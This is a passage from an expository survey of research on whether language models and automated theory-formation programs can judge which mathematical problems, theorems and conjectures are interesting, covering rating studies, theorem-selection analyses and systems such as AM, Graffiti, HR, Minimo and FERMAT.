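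The researchers then compared each model's average rating of every problem with the human average. The squared correlation, which is the fraction of the variance that two sets of ratings share, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. Between random halves of the human raters, it averaged 0.72. Mistral's models came closest to the human ratings.

The best model appears to agree with people more than people agree with each other only because the two figures were calculated differently. The human figure compares halves of the group, while the models were compared with the whole group, whose average is less noisy. The usual correction for this puts the ceiling on agreement at about 0.9. The mix of problems also made agreement fairly easy. Someone who noticed only that 28 + 13 is dull, and that a two-step puzzle is duller than a five-step one, would probably match a good part of the variance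 in people's ratings.

The agreement between models and people looks weaker when ratings of interest are compared with ratings of difficulty. Each person's two sets of ratings were only moderately related, sharing 0.47 of their variance on average, with large differences from person to person. For most of the reasoning models (those trained to write long working before they answer), the figure was 0.9 or more. It was 0.96 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.86 for GPT-5. Part of the gap may be noise, since one person's ratings of ten problems are less steady than those of a model that answers many times. Still, these models came close to treating interest and difficulty as the same thing.

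The models also failed to match the spread of human ratings. Suppose half of the people give a problem 30 and the other half give it 70, while a model always gives it 50. The averages match, but every human rating would have to move 20 points to match the model's. Mishra and colleagues measured this distance, known as the Wasserstein distance, for every problem. It averaged 9.5 points between random halves of the human group and between 15 and 22 for most models, with GPT-5 and o3 near the top of that range. Only the small Mistral 7B, at 12.4, was close to the human figure. This owes a lot to randomness, because its distance rose to 19 when the researchers lowered the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

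Pooling the answers of several models brought them closer to the spread of human answers. The researchers tried every combination and found that three Mistral models and o3 together came as close to the human spread as half of the people did to the other half. The result held up when they chose the pool on some problems and tested it on others. GPT-5 and o3 pooled together were hardly better than either alone. Such a pool is useful for simulating a crowd, but it does not help a researcher decide which problem to work on.

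Choosing research problems mostly means turning ideas down, and models seem bad at that in other sciences too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares model judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. Experts rated weak ideas harshly, but the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Urging them to use extreme scores widened their ratings only slightly. The models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' 4.36.

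### Reasons, and problems that models write

One of the researchers went to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and surveyed 48 competitors. Most of the Olympiad problems in the survey got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings, so the researchers compared only the reasons for finding problems interesting. Before rating any problems, the competitors marked how important each of 11 factors was in making a problem interesting, on a four-point scale from "not important" to "very important". For every factor, their answers covered the whole scale. The researchers asked each model the same question 50 times, and all the models except two from Mistral used only one or two of the four levels for most factors.

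The reasons the competitors most often ticked for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that its solution was elegant. These reasons reflect Hardy's criterion of economy, and difficulty for its own sake is not among them. The competitors were teenagers with an exceptional gift for contest problems, though, and research mathematicians might answer differently.

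Mishra and colleagues also asked three models to write 30 interesting contest problems each. They discarded 12 that made no sense, all from Mistral 7B, and showed 24 of the others to 30 new participants, who did not know that models had written them. The average ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B, 62 for o3 and 63 for Alibaba's Qwen, and did not differ significantly. The highest-rated problem, from Qwen, averaged 83. It was to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions.

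The researchers concluded that models can write engaging problems once someone has removed the invalid ones. The average rating of 60 is hard to interpret, however, because the same people rated no human-written problems for comparison, and the advertisement had asked only for people who enjoy mathematics. One Mistral problem that scored 75 involves solving two pairs of simultaneous equations and finding the remainder when one answer is divided by another. As printed, the equations make the first number 11.4, so the remainder isn't a whole number.

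The models were much worse at judging these problems than at judging human-written ones. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with people's, which explains 11% of the variance and could be chance. Models that had matched people well on the contest problems did no better here than the others. This is a problem for any system that writes its own questions and uses a model to pick the good ones, because the evidence that models judge well is weakest for machine-written questions. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for conjectures. A model and an expert mathematician, who did not know the model's scores, rated 15 machine-written conjectures, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.60. With one expert and 15 conjectures, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85.

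### The theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff studied which theorems mathematicians had singled out, first in Mathlib. Contributors begin most files with a description, which often lists the file's main results, 3,205 theorems in all. Curators keep four lists of notable theorems, including a well-known list of 100 and the contents of an undergraduate course. The community also gives some theorems names, such as Fermat's little theorem, and Gangloff found 1,684 of these. Contributors, curators and the community chose very different theorems among the 237,115 in the study. For any two of these groups, only 3 to 10% of the theorems chosen by at least one were chosen by both.

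Gangloff calls each such group an evaluator and supposes that it has a value function, which gives every theorem a number. Each theorem *x* has a profile *φ(x)*, a list of measurements such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof, how many layers of earlier results lie beneath it, and how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on. The evaluator *c* has a weight for each measurement, and the value is the weighted sum

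*I_c(x)* = *w_c* · *φ(x)*.

Nobody can observe this value directly, so Gangloff assumes that the evaluator is more likely to single out a theorem with a higher value, and finds the weights that best separate the theorems each group chose from the others. The measurements are percentiles within a subfield, so a theorem doesn't score higher just for belonging to an area where all proofs are long.

In a simplified version with five measurements, the weights were 0.46 for the depth of the chain of earlier results, 0.34 for the length of the proof relative to the statement, 0.30 for the number of hypotheses, 0.16 for the mix of areas and 0.09 for the size of the statement. A theorem one standard deviation above average in depth and in relative proof length, and average otherwise, has a value 0.46 + 0.34 = 0.80 higher than an average theorem, which multiplies the odds that somebody singles it out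 by about 2.2. Gangloff trusts only the signs of the weights, because weight can shift between correlated measurements.

To test a score, one can take a random theorem that an evaluator singled out and a random one from the same subfield that the evaluator did not. The AUROC is the chance that the score ranks the chosen theorem higher, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff's results for Mathlib were:

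| What ranks the theorems | Main results of a file | Theorems on lists | Theorems with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All measurements available before anyone uses the theorem | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
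| Measurements and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Programs that search for new theorems often use the ratio of proof length to statement length to estimate how interesting a theorem is. This ratio is well above chance, but even the depth of the chain is a better guide. Some of its failures are easy to see, because Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines and many routine calculations are long.

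Difficulty is an even worse guide to which theorems people single out. Gangloff had an automated prover attempt 8,539 theorems, 32 times each. It proved 38% of theorems drawn at random but only 8% of those that people had singled out, so the latter are harder on the whole. But ranking theorems by difficulty alone scored only 0.53 to 0.56, partly because the prover failed on most theorems whether or not anyone had singled them out. A model that equates interest with difficulty, as the reasoning models nearly did with contest problems, would capture only a small part of what mathematicians value.

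### Knowing the canon

The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. Gangloff hid each theorem's name and had the model rate the theorem from 0, a routine technical lemma, to 9, a famous landmark. On about 24,000 theorems he also showed it the proof. On these, the judge scored 0.761 for main results, against 0.748 for the measurements, 0.820 against 0.775 for listed theorems, and 0.794 against 0.812 for named ones. The two methods are effectively tied, except that the judge is better at predicting which theorems are listed.

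Gangloff argues that the judge's lead does not come from recognising famous statements from its training. If it did, the lead would be largest on the lists of landmark theorems and disappear on the undergraduate course, but it is about the same on every list. The judge would also be ahead on named theorems, which are famous almost by definition, but it is slightly behind. He concludes that the judge knows the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list. No measurement of a theorem and its proof captures this, because it is a fact about the mathematical community.

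This argument rules out simple recall of famous theorems, but it doesn't show that the judge detects anything in the mathematics that the measurements don't capture. Knowing the canon includes knowing the reputations of its theorems, and new theorems don't have reputations yet.

Gangloff tested the role of memory more directly with 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, looking at which of each paper's results the authors stated in the introduction. The judge, shown only statements, scored 0.669. The measurements were much weaker, at 0.529 for the statement and 0.626 for the proof, since an informal proof rarely spells out everything it depends on. He then repeated the test on 1,418 papers from November 2025 to August 2026, which appeared after the judge's release. The judge should have done worse on these if it had been remembering papers, but it scored 0.702, compared with 0.674 on older papers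 from the same fields. Gangloff attributes the improvement to the newer files being more complete. This result is good evidence that a model can tell which of a paper's results its authors consider important without having read the paper before, although authors may also word their main results differently from their lemmas.

### Shared and personal taste

Because every evaluator has a set of weights, Gangloff could measure how much of their taste is common. He fitted shared weights for all three groups and a small deviation for each. Let *A* be the AUROC that a group's own weights achieve on its choices, and *A*₀ the AUROC of the shared weights on the same choices. Then

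share = (*A*₀ − 0.5) / (*A* − 0.5).

Guessing would score 0.5, so the comparison uses only the part of each score above 0.5. For the contributors who mark main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the contributors' own weights scored 0.783. The shared weights therefore achieved 0.258/0.283, or 91%, of the above-chance score of the contributors' own weights. The figure is 99% for the listed theorems and 98% for the named ones.

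These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because each group's own choices help determine the shared weights. Gangloff also trained weights on one group alone and tested them on another. Weights trained on the named theorems ranked the contributors' main results with an AUROC of 0.706, which is 73% of the signal by the same formula, even though the two groups chose almost entirely different theorems.

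The weights might only reflect a culture that Mathlib's contributors share, so Gangloff tried them on two other formal libraries with their own communities and conventions. In the library of the proof assistant Metamath, the weights ranked the theorems on the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to that library did, scoring 0.769 against 0.778. Metamath's contributors also name elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and on these the weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing. People name some results because they are in constant use, and the weights rank those near the bottom because they favor deep proofs.

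Gangloff's most surprising result is that taste doesn't seem to differ between subfields. When he fitted separate weights for subfields such as algebra and probability, they predicted the choices in those areas slightly worse than the weights for all of Mathlib. The same happened with about 30 categories of research papers. Gowers's account of two cultures would suggest that taste does differ. But the measurements don't distinguish a sharp estimate from a classification, so the study would not detect a difference if analysts preferred estimates and algebraists preferred classifications. Weights for a single subfield are also noisier because they come from fewer theorems, which could hide a small difference.

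Individual authors differ in which theorems they put in the introduction. Gangloff took the 500 most prolific authors in the sample of papers, divided each author's papers into two halves, and estimated from each half how the author's choices departed from the common pattern. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. So a mathematician's taste is stable enough to detect from these choices, but knowing it improved the AUROC for the author's other papers by only 0.008.

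### Later choices

An explorer has to judge theorems that nobody else has judged yet. To imitate this, Gangloff went back through Mathlib's history to four dates between January 2024 and July 2025. He trained the weights on the curated lists as they stood at each date, then ranked the theorems that existed but were not yet on a list. The ranking from the measurements predicted which theorems curators would add later with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge's ranking did so with 0.85 to 0.89. These scores are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because many of the additions were classics that had not yet been listed. The judge's highest-ranked additions included Roth's theorem, from the 1950s, and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem.

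Predicting later citations is a harder test. Gangloff collected sentences in which a later paper cites a numbered result, such as Theorem 3.2, and tried to predict which of a paper's results would attract such citations. The measurements and the judge together scored 0.601. Two of the authors' own choices together scored higher, at 0.625: whether they put the result in the introduction, and whether they called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma. Adding the measurements and the judge to these raised the score by 0.025. A model from 2024 therefore provided a little information about a theorem's future use beyond what the authors' choices revealed.

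Definitions, which matter most for theory building, were harder still. Mathlib's contributors list main definitions as well as main results. Measurements available in advance predicted which definitions they listed with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.677 for the definitions' later use and 0.549 for the judge. Weights from theorems were barely better than chance on definitions, at 0.522. Gangloff's evidence that a definition's form does not predict its use comes from 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024. Form did not improve predictions of their current use once their use at that date was taken into account.

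Choosing the right version of a theorem is also part of taste. Euler, for example, stated his rule for any number of bridges, not just seven. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, had a model write duller versions of them, such as special cases, weaker statements and needless generalisations, and kept the versions that an automated prover could prove. With trivial rewordings removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of cases, against 26% for guessing. Weights fitted for this task reached 62%, but most of that success came from the text just before the theorem in its file, which leads up to the version the author chose. Without that text, and with the trivial rewordings included, the weights reached 33%, against 21% for guessing. Weights trained only on the other kinds of variant ranked special cases above the real theorem most of the time.

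### Predicting taste and having it

A weighted sum of about 15 measurements does roughly as well as the judge on most of these tests. Since a weighted sum has no taste, a good score doesn't prove that a model has taste. It may mean that mathematicians' choices follow regular patterns that simple measurements can detect, just as a critic's verdicts might be predictable from a film's length and director.

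But human taste may consist largely of such patterns, which mathematicians have learned from experience to notice without measuring. Poincaré thought that mathematicians could hardly state the rules that guide their choices, and Gangloff's weights are a crude attempt to state some. If so, a model that chooses as well as good mathematicians has their taste, however it works inside. I think that is right, but the evidence so far shows something much weaker. Models do well where mathematicians have already reached a consensus, and poorly on new definitions and the exact form of a theorem, which a mathematician has to choose before anyone else can help.

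People with exceptional taste are sometimes right when the community is wrong, but a test that scores taste by agreement treats them as mistaken. Gottlob Frege published a new system of logic in 1879, and it attracted little attention for about two decades, though logicians now regard it as a founding work of their subject. A model that perfectly predicted what mathematicians found interesting in 1890 would have ranked Frege's system low, and the test would have counted that ranking as correct. Testing for exceptional taste would require letting models choose questions or definitions, then waiting to see which choices other people built on.

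Gangloff's figures also have no human baseline, so a judge that scores 0.76 on main results might be far worse than an expert reading the same file, or about as good. He acknowledges that the labels are imperfect. Famous authors get more citations, a theorem may be on a syllabus because it is easy to teach, and a useful technical lemma may be cited often by people who find it dull.

The models are also old. Gangloff's judges date from 2024, and the newest model in the contest study was GPT-5. All of them are much weaker than the systems that solved the famous problems of 2026. Newer models may well have better taste, but size alone seems to matter little here. Llama 3.1 is more than twice the size of Qwen2.5-32B, and the two gave very similar rankings.

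### Guessing truth and difficulty before a proof

Intuition, unlike taste, can be tested against right answers. The simplest test is to ask a model whether a statement is true. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) provides a large supply of statements. It studies sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one and need not satisfy any law, not even *x* · *y* = *y* · *x*. The project took 4,694 short laws like this one and determined, for all 22,033,636 ordered pairs, whether the first law implies the second. It does in about 37% of them. *Less Is More* (2026) studies a contest in which a language model has to say whether one law implies another without help from other software, so it has to rely on pattern recognition instead of searching for a proof.

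Accuracy on a random sample of these pairs would be misleading. One of the laws is *x* = *y*, which holds only if the set has at most one element. Every law holds in such a set, so *x* = *y* implies all 4,694 of them. The project found that 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to *x* = *y*, and implications from these laws make up about seven million of the 8.2 million true ones. Answering "true" whenever the first law is one of the 1,496, and "false" otherwise, would be right 95% of the time. Any law that equates *x* with an expression that doesn't contain *x* is one of them, so many are easy to recognise, and a test of intuition has to leave them out.

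Judging difficulty is another part of intuition, and what is hard for people is often different from what is hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.34 between how difficult problems were for 35 models and how difficult people rated them. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models were poor at directly judging how difficult American school pupils would find multiple-choice questions, but did better when researchers had them play a classroom of pupils of different abilities and counted the mistakes. Gemma predicted real pupils' performance better than Llama and Qwen, which are stronger at mathematics, perhaps because a model that rarely gets school questions wrong is bad at imitating someone who does.

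For research, it matters most whether a model can tell which open problems it will be able to solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* studied 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, which an earlier GPT model had scored for how likely somebody was to solve them soon. The conjectures that stronger models later claimed to prove had an average score of 0.34, compared with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, and the scores of the two groups overlapped a great deal.

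Apparent progress was even less informative. Neither the length of an attempt nor the number of claims proved in it predicted whether the next attempt would succeed. A typical failed attempt contained five to eight statements with proofs and gave readers the impression that a solution was close.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* gives the results for the 100 conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had picked as ones it could probably settle. The researchers removed eight that already had solutions, five of which the model had thought were open, and another five whose statements were defective. The model's average forecast chance of solving each of the remaining 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have given a smaller average squared error.

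The model's forecasts ranked problems better than they estimated its chance of solving them. When a problem it solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time, so a mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the highest forecasts than to pick at random. But the model solved only about 5% of the problems with forecasts in the fifties or sixties, three of the 17 in the seventies and three of the eight in the eighties, and it failed on the only one at 90%.

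That 71% comes from nine successes, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from just over 50% to about 90%. The successes also weren't independent. One argument settled two related problems and another settled three, so there were about six separate ideas. Almost all of the successes came from the half of the list that the model had picked as lesser known. It solved only one of the better-known conjectures, and it had given that one its lowest possible forecast.

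The model tended to be overconfident after reducing a conjecture to a simpler statement, because it treated the rest as nearly done. It reduced one problem, with a 90% forecast, to a family of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Another, at 85%, was reduced to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities and stayed open. People make this mistake too, and a reduction can be real progress, but judging which lines of attack are promising includes recognizing when the remaining step contains all the difficulty.

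On the random sample of 200 conjectures, models offered solutions to 125, a far higher rate than nine out of 87. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that the model chose badly. Many of the 125 were standard counterexamples to carelessly worded conjectures, and each solution was checked only by a fresh copy of the model that had produced it. For the geometric conjectures, the researchers excluded answers that exploited a badly worded question and checked the proofs in Lean, though some of those proofs assume geometric facts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain.

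The researchers also didn't control how much work the model put into each problem. If it worked longest on the problems it preferred, some of its apparent foresight comes from the extra effort. Giving every problem the same budget would rule this out, as would including problems that the model predicted it was unlikely to solve.

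## Programs built to invent concepts and conjectures

The experiments so far asked models to judge statements that people had already written. A program that forms a theory has to produce the statements and the concepts in them, and select which to keep. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, and most run the same loop. The program starts with a few concepts, combines them by fixed operations to make new ones, and proposes statements about them. It tries to prove or refute each statement, scores the results, and then builds on those that scored well.

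The operations can be simple. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, a system with nine operations for making definitions. Suppose it starts with only zero, equality and the successor function, which adds one to a number. Applying the successor function *n* times to *x* gives *x* + *n*, which defines addition. Adding *x* repeatedly, starting from zero, gives multiplication. The condition that some number times *x* equals *y* defines "*x* divides *y*". Counting the numbers that divide *y* gives the number of divisors, and requiring that count to be two gives the primes.

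That is only five operations, but a program has to search for the right five. If each of the nine operations could apply to any one concept, there would be 27 choices at the first step, 36 at the second and 63 at the fifth, which makes almost 150 million sequences of five. Nearly all of them produce dull concepts, so a program needs a score for choosing which concepts to build on.

### AM, Graffiti and HR

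Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician), a program from the mid-1970s, explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. One rule was to examine extreme cases. When AM applied this rule to the number of divisors, it found the numbers with very few divisors, which include the primes, and those with unusually many, which Ramanujan had studied in 1915. It also conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, as Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. AM judged its conjectures by its rules and by examples, and did not try to prove them.

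AM found fewer good ideas as it moved away from sets, because the rules Lenat had written gave little guidance about the new concepts. He concluded that a program would have to invent new rules as it went, and wrote a successor, Eurisko, to do that. He and John Seely Brown also attributed part of AM's success to its notation. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, in which a small change to a meaningful program about lists often gives another meaningful program.

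Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the mid-1980s, proposed inequalities between quantities that people had already defined for graphs, and did not invent concepts of its own. It discarded any inequality that failed for a graph in its database. Davila (2024), in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*, explains that this still left far too many statements, most of them uninformative. Fajtlowicz's solution, the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps a conjecture only if it gives a stronger bound than all the accepted ones for at least one graph in the database.

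For example, suppose Graffiti is generating lower bounds on the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined. Suppose its database holds a triangle, a ring of five vertices and a star with four arms, whose independence numbers are 1, 2 and 4, and that it has already accepted that the independence number is at least the number of vertices divided by one more than the largest degree. This gives bounds of 1, 5/3 and 1. The conjecture that the independence number is at least 1 is true, but Graffiti rejects it because it doesn't improve the existing bound for any of the three graphs. Graffiti keeps the conjecture that the independence number is at least the largest degree minus one, which gives 1, 1 and 3, because it improves the bound for the star.

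The third conjecture is false, because a graph of four vertices that are all joined to each other has largest degree 3 and independence number 1. Graffiti would drop the conjecture once someone added that graph to the database, so the quality of its output depended on the examples people gave it. The rule also gives no natural stopping point unless the user tells the program to stop when every graph in the database meets one of the bounds exactly. In the example, only the triangle meets a bound exactly.

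Davila cites more than 30 papers that followed up Graffiti's conjectures in graph theory and mathematical chemistry. In 1988, for instance, Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between vertices in a connected graph is at most the independence number. Davila's own program, TxGraffiti, produced the conjecture that if every vertex in a graph has the same degree, the independence number is at most the matching number, the largest number of edges no two of which share an endpoint.

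This last conjecture has a short proof, and the hard part was thinking to compare the two quantities. Suppose every vertex has degree *r*, at least 1. Any *m* vertices from an independent set send out *r* × *m* edges, and each vertex outside the set can receive at most *r* of them, so the *m* vertices have at least *m* neighbours between them. A theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935 then lets us pair every vertex in the independent set with a different neighbour, and these pairs are the edges we need.

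Simon Colton's HR program, from the late 1990s, went back to making concepts. Its users supplied axioms or tables of examples in algebra, graph theory or number theory. HR built new concepts with a small set of production rules, and made conjectures when, for example, two concepts built in different ways had the same examples. One of its concepts was the refactorable number, a number divisible by the number of its divisors. Twelve is refactorable because it has six divisors. Colton later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined the same numbers in 1990, under another name.

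### A score that favours a trivial concept

HR chose what to develop partly by scoring features of each concept. Tsoukalas and colleagues turned five of these features into formulas to compare them with learned scores. *Applicability* is the fraction of known objects that are examples of the concept. *Comprehensibility* is one divided by the number of operations used to build the concept, and *parsimony* is one divided by its number of inputs. *Productivity* measures how often the program has used the concept to make others, and *novelty* compares the concept's examples with those of other concepts.

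Suppose a program already has "divides" and "equals", and knows the numbers from 1 to 10. Using the same number on both sides of "*x* equals *y*" gives the concept "equals itself" in one operation. Counting divisors and requiring two of them gives "prime" in two operations. Neither concept has any productivity yet, and leaving novelty aside, the scores are:

| Feature | "Equals itself" | "Prime" |
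|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 10/10 = 1 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Comprehensibility | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Parsimony | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 1.9 |

The program would therefore build on "equals itself", which is true of every number, and produce more concepts that are true of every number. Rewarding rare concepts instead would not help, because "even prime", which applies only to 2, would score higher than "prime".

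The author of a scoring rule can patch each such failure with another rule, but the rules pile up, as they did in AM, which had 243. Mishra and colleagues observe that these systems often needed hundreds of hand-coded heuristics, which limited how far they could grow and how well they carried over to new areas. Even a formula for novelty is easy to get wrong. The one printed in the FERMAT paper gives a higher score to a concept that has the same examples as many others, when it should give a lower one. That may be why it did about as well as choosing at random.

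### Minimo: conjectures that are hard but provable

Poesia and colleagues replaced the hand-written scores with the aim of proposing the hardest statements the program can still prove. Their system, Minimo, is a small language model with about 8.5 million parameters and no training on human text. It receives the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or commutative groups. The logic axioms are the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if and only if". The arithmetic axioms cover zero, the successor function, addition, multiplication and induction. The group axioms describe a commutative operation with an identity and inverses.

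As its model writes a statement, Minimo allows only symbols that could come next in a well-formed one, so even an untrained model doesn't write gibberish. Minimo then searches for a proof, with the same model suggesting steps and estimating whether each position will lead to a proof. A proof counts as hard if the model considered its steps improbable. After each batch, Minimo labels the hardest 10% of the proved statements "hard", the easiest half "trivial" and the rest "easy". It trains the model on these labels so that the model can be prompted for hard statements in the next batch. As the model gets better at proving, statements that used to be hard become easy, and it has to generate harder ones.

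Minimo's search can prove only 10 to 20% of the conjectures in a first batch, so there is little to learn from at the start. To get more training data, Minimo also learns from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo saves this statement with its proof, as if it had been the goal. One search can yield hundreds of such statements.

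The researchers ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each subject. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. The longest proofs grew from 5 steps to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. When the system did not learn from failures, it ended up producing easy statements. In arithmetic, these often concluded that 0 = 0 under assumptions the proof didn't need.

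They also tested whether this practice helped with mathematics that people care about, using 35 theorems of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to write proofs in Lean. Minimo had trained on neither set, but it proved more of both as training went on. Only the final version proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. These are small tests, but the gains came entirely from training on problems the system had set itself.

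Minimo recovered no concepts, because it has no way to add a definition or reuse a theorem it has proved. It made conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. By the last round, the conjecture about groups with the longest proof was that if the identity *e* equals (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))). Multiplying by *e* changes nothing, so the conclusion repeats the assumption with extra copies of *e*, yet the proof takes nine steps. Rewarding difficulty doesn't separate this conjecture from a deep theorem, which fits the evidence that difficulty is a poor guide to what mathematicians single out.

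Poesia and colleagues see two main obstacles to discovering deep theories. One is the fixed library, because proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so the search soon can't reach anything interesting. The other is that a larger library would give the search too many possible steps to list. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) compares Minimo with FERMAT and with DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, and argues that learning from results must include developing abstractions as well as getting better at proving.

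### FERMAT: evolving the score

FERMAT has nine operations for making definitions and four for making conjectures, such as stating that one property implies another or that nothing has a given property. It sends its conjectures about number theory to the automated prover Z3. The theory it builds is a network in which each concept or statement points to those FERMAT made from it.

Tsoukalas and colleagues' new step was to have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write the scoring functions as short computer programs. Over 64 rounds, they tested each function by using it to guide FERMAT, gave the better functions back to the model as examples, and asked for new ones. Every eight rounds, the model also picked out useful pieces of the best programs and put them in a library for later programs to use. They call the full method EvoAbstract. Without the library, it is essentially FunSearch, an earlier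 method from DeepMind.

The reward was one point for each item FERMAT found from a fixed list. For number theory, the list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, up to Goldbach's conjecture. For the field with 27 elements, a finite number system that allows division, the list had 67 items. The table shows the average number of items found in one-minute runs.

| How FERMAT scores concepts | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
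|---|---|---|---|
| No score, random choices | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Comprehensibility, the best of HR's features | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Functions written by GPT-4o in one attempt, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| The best of 64 such functions | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution helped a great deal, but the library did not clearly help. EvoAbstract's slight lead in basic arithmetic is well within the variation between its four runs, and it came second in the other two settings. GPT-4o's own functions for scoring how interesting a concept is did little better than random choice. They favoured concepts with long histories and many connections, so they gave high scores to irrelevant early concepts, which led the search further and further from the list.

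From zero, successor and equality, the system recovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Primality takes one more operation, but the researchers report it only for runs that started from basic arithmetic. Those runs also found powers. In the field with 27 elements, the sum of three copies of any element is zero. The system found the concept of adding three copies of an element but not the conjecture that the result is always zero.

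Even the best average was only 24 of the 180 items, or 13%. Like the scoring rule in the example above, the evolved functions also scored equality too highly, and this filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. When a run found primality, the network had often grown so large that FERMAT could hardly develop it.

These numbers also overstate the quality of the learned scores, because the researchers evolved the functions on the same list they used to compare them. They show that evolution can produce a score that steers towards a textbook's contents. Testing whether the score captures anything more general would require a second textbook on a subject not used in the evolution.

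### Letting proof guide the search

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, gave their program no list of targets and wanted to see whether it would arrive at homology. This concept grew out of Euler's observation that in a polyhedron without holes, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a torus, a ring-shaped surface, the result is 0. This quantity is called the Euler characteristic, and in 1895 Poincaré explained it with what mathematicians now call Betti numbers, which come from homology. For the surfaces in these tests, *b*₀ counts separate pieces, *b*₁ is 2 for a torus and 0 for a sphere, and *b*₂ is 1 for both. The Euler characteristic is *b*₀ − *b*₁ + *b*₂.

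The data describe spheres and tori made of triangles. For each surface, two tables record which edges bound which triangles and which vertices bound which edges. The program receives only the sizes of these tables and two quantities from linear algebra, their ranks and nullities. One torus in the data has 313 vertices, 939 edges and 626 faces, so its Euler characteristic is 0. Its *b*₁ is the nullity of the second table minus the rank of the first, 627 − 625 = 2.

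Two agents play against each other. The conjecturing agent looks for formulas that fit the data it can see. It gets its largest reward when an automated prover proves a nontrivial one, and a small reward for longer statements. The skeptical agent chooses which surfaces the conjecturing agent sees, and loses when the conjecturing agent wins. For example, it could introduce tori after a conjecture that holds only for spheres. Neither agent is a language model, and the experiment ran on an ordinary laptop.

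The researchers then tested the system with parts removed. The formula-finder alone used neither the Euler characteristic nor *b*₁ in any of 750 statements. The full system used *b*₁ in 5.7% of its statements, and in 3.2% when the agents got no reward for proofs. The reward made almost no difference to use of the Euler characteristic, which appeared in 2.5% of statements with it and 2.4% without it. This matches the history, since Euler found his formula by looking at examples, while *b*₁ came from efforts to prove and repair it.

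The full system was also the only version that produced a proved statement relating the two ways of writing the Euler characteristic, such as "if *b*₁ = 0, then the Euler characteristic is 2". It did so again on data that included surfaces in several pieces. The researchers counted the formulas by checking for fixed combinations of symbols, which leaves little room for generous interpretation. But they also chose ranks and nullities as the program's vocabulary, so it could compute *b*₁ with one subtraction. They acknowledge that describing surfaces with linear algebra was itself a breakthrough, and that their experiment can't fully control for it.

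They also gave the numbers for the spheres and tori to language models and asked for an interesting formula. They read the answers themselves and counted one as a success if it identified the data as describing surfaces and mentioned homology. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts, while GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.2 Pro and two older Claude models never did. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one.

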